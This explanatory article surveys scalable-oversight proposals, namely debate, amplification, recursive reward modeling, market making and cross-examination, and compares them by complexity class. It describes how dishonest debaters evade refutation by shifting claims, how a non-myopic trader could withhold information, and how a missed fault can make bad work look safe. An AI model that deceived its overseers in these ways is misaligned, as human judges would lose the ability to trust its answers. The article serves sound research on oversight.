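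The "for all" in this comparison comes from having the assistant help the user by looking for faults in the agent's work. Suppose an agent designs a bridge, and the assistant is rewarded for naming a load that would break it. An optimal assistant finds such a load if one exists, so if it finds none, the bridge holds under every load. But an assistant that misses such a load makes a bad bridge look safe.

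Leike and colleagues draw two conclusions. First, the widespread belief that P and NP differ supports their assumption that evaluating work is often easier than doing it, though they note that yes/no questions can be an exception unless the answer comes with an explanation. Second, mathematicians can write almost any statement they care about with finitely many alternating quantifiers, which suggests that the method applies to a very general range of tasks. The second argument is weaker because the comparison with NP requires x and y to have polynomial length. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, needs only two quantifiers, but they range over infinitely many numbers.

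Hubinger used a different argument to reach EXP for recursive reward modeling. In his version, the human works out an answer with the model's help, then rates the model's answer by how close it is to their own. The model gets the best rating by giving the human's answer, so an optimal model behaves as it would in amplification. The same argument covers approval-based amplification. But reward modeling was supposed to let people rate work they could not do themselves, and in this proof the human does the work first. The proof shows that recursive reward modeling can imitate amplification, but not how well it works when people use it as intended.

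### Market making

Hubinger proposed market making in mid-2020, in *AI safety via market making*. For a yes/no question, one model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a human judge will answer yes after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, makes the argument that will move the judge's opinion as far as possible from that estimate. The models repeat this until the estimate stops changing. Developers then keep only the predictor.

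The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the judge says yes. A trader who knows an argument that would raise the probability of a yes to 70% could buy 100 shares for $40, make the argument and own shares worth $70 on average. If no trader can profit like this, no further argument would change the judge's mind.

Each model's objective must cover only the current step, a property Hubinger calls myopia. Otherwise the trader could earn more by releasing its information in tiny pieces. Christiano had given up on a similar proposal by Katja Grace for this reason.

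The complexity class of market making depends on what the trader may cite. A commenter on the post placed the basic scheme at NP, because the judge has to check everything in the transcript. For example, suppose the judge must find the sum of a million numbers but can add only two at a time. A debate can narrow a disagreement to a single number in about 20 halvings. Market making would need about a million additions, because the judge has no reason to trust the trader's subtotals.

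Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the predictor's answers to other questions. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7 and the predictor wrongly gives a total of 18. The trader points out that the predictor gives 8 for the first half and 9 for the second. The judge adds these and settles on 17, so the predictor loses. If the predictor is right about shorter lists, any answer other than 17 loses in this way. The same reasoning applies to the shorter lists, down to single numbers that the judge can read directly.

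This is the same recursion as in amplification, with the predictor's answers replacing the copies'. It reaches EXP with plain-text messages and R with pointers. Market making therefore rises from NP to R if the judge can use pointers and trust unchecked predictions.

The commenter doubted that training could work this way. Early on, many predictions are wrong, and the judge would give feedback as if they were right. Two false predictions can also support each other, as when 2 + 5 = 8 is justified by 8 − 5 = 2 and vice versa. In a debate, the opponent can point out a short circular argument like this because the whole argument is displayed. Another participant noted that errors build up along long chains of predictions.

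The predictor may not settle on the truth even without such errors. Suppose the judge must estimate how many of 1,000 tossed coins show heads but can look at only ten, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the trader reveals coins at random, each one moves the judge's estimate by half a head in a direction the predictor can't foresee. The trader would earn nothing if the predictor gave the true total and the judge accepted it, so it has no reason to help bring that about. Hubinger answered that a trader that reasons this way is not myopic, because it considers how its policy affects the predictor. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether training could reliably produce the kind of myopia he wanted.

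### Cross-examination

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debate experiments that OpenAI ran with human debaters in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by changing what they claimed to have meant.

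Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10: three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. There are only four. If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list looks fine by itself, and a debate that follows only one branch never reveals that 5 is on both.

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice from just after she made the claim. The copy can't see the later debate or communicate with other copies. Bob asks one copy whether the first range includes 5 and another whether the second does. If both say yes, Alice has counted 5 twice. If either says no, one of her counts is wrong. Bob then quotes the answers to the judge, who doesn't have to follow the rest of the questioning.

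Barnes and colleagues thought that this helped in practice, and also give a theoretical result that it raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. For example, a puzzle might have 2¹⁰⁰ switches and a short program that generates its rules. Alice claims that some setting of the switches obeys every rule. She can't write the setting out, but each switch has a 100-bit number, so Bob can ask a copy of her about any switch.

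If Alice knew which rule was in dispute, she could say switch 7 was on for one rule and off for another. Identical copies of Alice that receive only the switch's number must give the same answer every time, so their answers describe one fixed setting of all the switches. If that setting breaks a rule, Bob names the rule, and the judge checks the few switches it mentions. Puzzles like this are among the hardest problems in NEXP.

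Cross-examination puts debate in a higher complexity class, but it does not make it feasible for Bob to find the broken rule among exponentially many. The team's next problem was obfuscated arguments.

### The case for ranking

Irving has argued that the classes are useful because people are unreliable. Other things being equal, he expects a scheme that reaches a higher class to give people more help noticing problems with an AI system.

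Cross-examination supports his view. Barnes and colleagues added it because real debaters kept changing their stories, and the proof uses it to stop Alice from changing hers. The comparison between debate and basic market making is also informative, because a judge who needs 20 steps to settle a sum has a real advantage over one who needs a million, even though adding a list of numbers is in P.

The other proofs have a weaker connection to practice. A commenter on Hubinger's list valued such proofs for showing how a scheme is meant to outperform a human. By that standard, the original debate proof is more convincing than the newer ones, because real debaters might also narrow down a disagreement. In those, the participants simulate a Turing machine step by step, which the commenter did not expect any of the schemes to do in practice.

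### What the ranking leaves out

The list gives lower bounds, so a scheme's low position may only mean that nobody has found a better strategy for the human yet. Weak HCH moved up a class in six days without any change to the scheme. Also, nobody has ruled out that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are the same class, and if they are, debate, weak HCH and debate with cross-examination would rank equally.

The ranking also depends on the version of each scheme. Amplification alone can rank anywhere from P to R, depending on its recursion depth and message format. With polynomial depth and plain-text messages, it ranks equal to debate. Debate can also go beyond NEXP if the debaters can commit to an unlimited table of data and share pointers into it. The top row of the list therefore mostly reflects the use of pointers. No real computer has unlimited memory, and a pointer into unlimited data may be too long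 for a judge to read.

Irving doubted that "market making = R" was the right theorem. He thought the existing formal version left out a practical limit on the available human data, and that a more realistic version might reach only a smaller complexity class. He had no formal model to support this intuition, and he still considered market making an interesting scheme.

Irving also uses relativisation to rule schemes out. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two cooperating AI systems that can't communicate can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP. This matches the power of debate with cross-examination. In 2020 Ji and colleagues proved that two systems sharing entangled quantum particles can go beyond R, which would put them at the top of Hubinger's list. Both proofs rely on algebra that fails when the judge is a black box, so Irving rejects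 these schemes for human judges. But a scheme that doesn't relativise in general may still work in special cases, such as the robust computations that Chen and colleagues studied.

Robustness to human error is harder to include in a ranking by complexity class. Irving suggests that debates with more than two players might discourage a losing debater from gambling on a risky lie, but this benefit doesn't appear in the standard model because its judge is deterministic. Leike and colleagues ask whether, in recursive reward modeling, an assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent. Hubinger assumes in his proofs that every model is optimal, so this question doesn't arise.

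In later comments, Irving describes debate and amplification as faster ways to evaluate a large computation. For debate, that computation would in principle have people follow every branch instead of only the one the debaters choose. He asks whether the full computation stays safe under small changes, and whether training produces one of those safe versions. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, apart from any problem with training. In that case, a scheme that reaches a higher class may only allow a larger biased computation.

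AI systems can also be useful without solving problems outside P. A commenter on Hubinger's list imagined an AI system writing the first good program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine, a calculation that could be in P. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes constant time, but mathematicians needed centuries to find the proof.

### Other ways to compare proposals

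Seven weeks before the complexity list, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared schemes by four other criteria. He asked whether people would want a model to pursue the training objective, and whether training produces a model that does pursue it. He also asked whether a leading developer could use the method without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. A complexity class is mainly relevant to the last criterion, and even there it leaves out a lot. For example, Hubinger thought amplification might fall short if trees of people could not reproduce flashes of insight.

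His main reason for preferring market making to debate in some respects was also unrelated to its complexity class. Debate requires a debater to optimize only for the current debate, which may last many steps, while market making requires its models to optimize only for the current step. He expected the single-step requirement to be easier to verify.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses measures other than complexity class. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate as approaches based on the same intuition. They credit the 2018 debate paper with formalising that intuition in terms of complexity, but do not rank the three by class. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures how much a scheme favours truth-telling over deception, and tests this measure on debate. It can be used to compare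 schemes that have no complexity proof, but the results depend on the models and questions tested.

Market making received little attention for several years. The AI Alignment Forum's page *Market making (AI safety technique)* is a stub that lists three posts. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) revived the idea for language models, but its argument is about incentives. It presents market making as a possible alternative to debate, with truth-seeking coming from an equilibrium of incentives rather than a contest of persuasion.

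Researchers still use complexity classes, but they now focus more on how much work a protocol requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use PSPACE/poly in their 2026 paper, where they ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Irving still discusses protocols that go beyond NEXP, but he notes that while the judge's work in them stays polynomial, the AI systems may have to do an unlimited amount of work in advance. With competing debaters and pointers, a dishonest debater can't force an honest one to do significantly more work than an honest debate would require.
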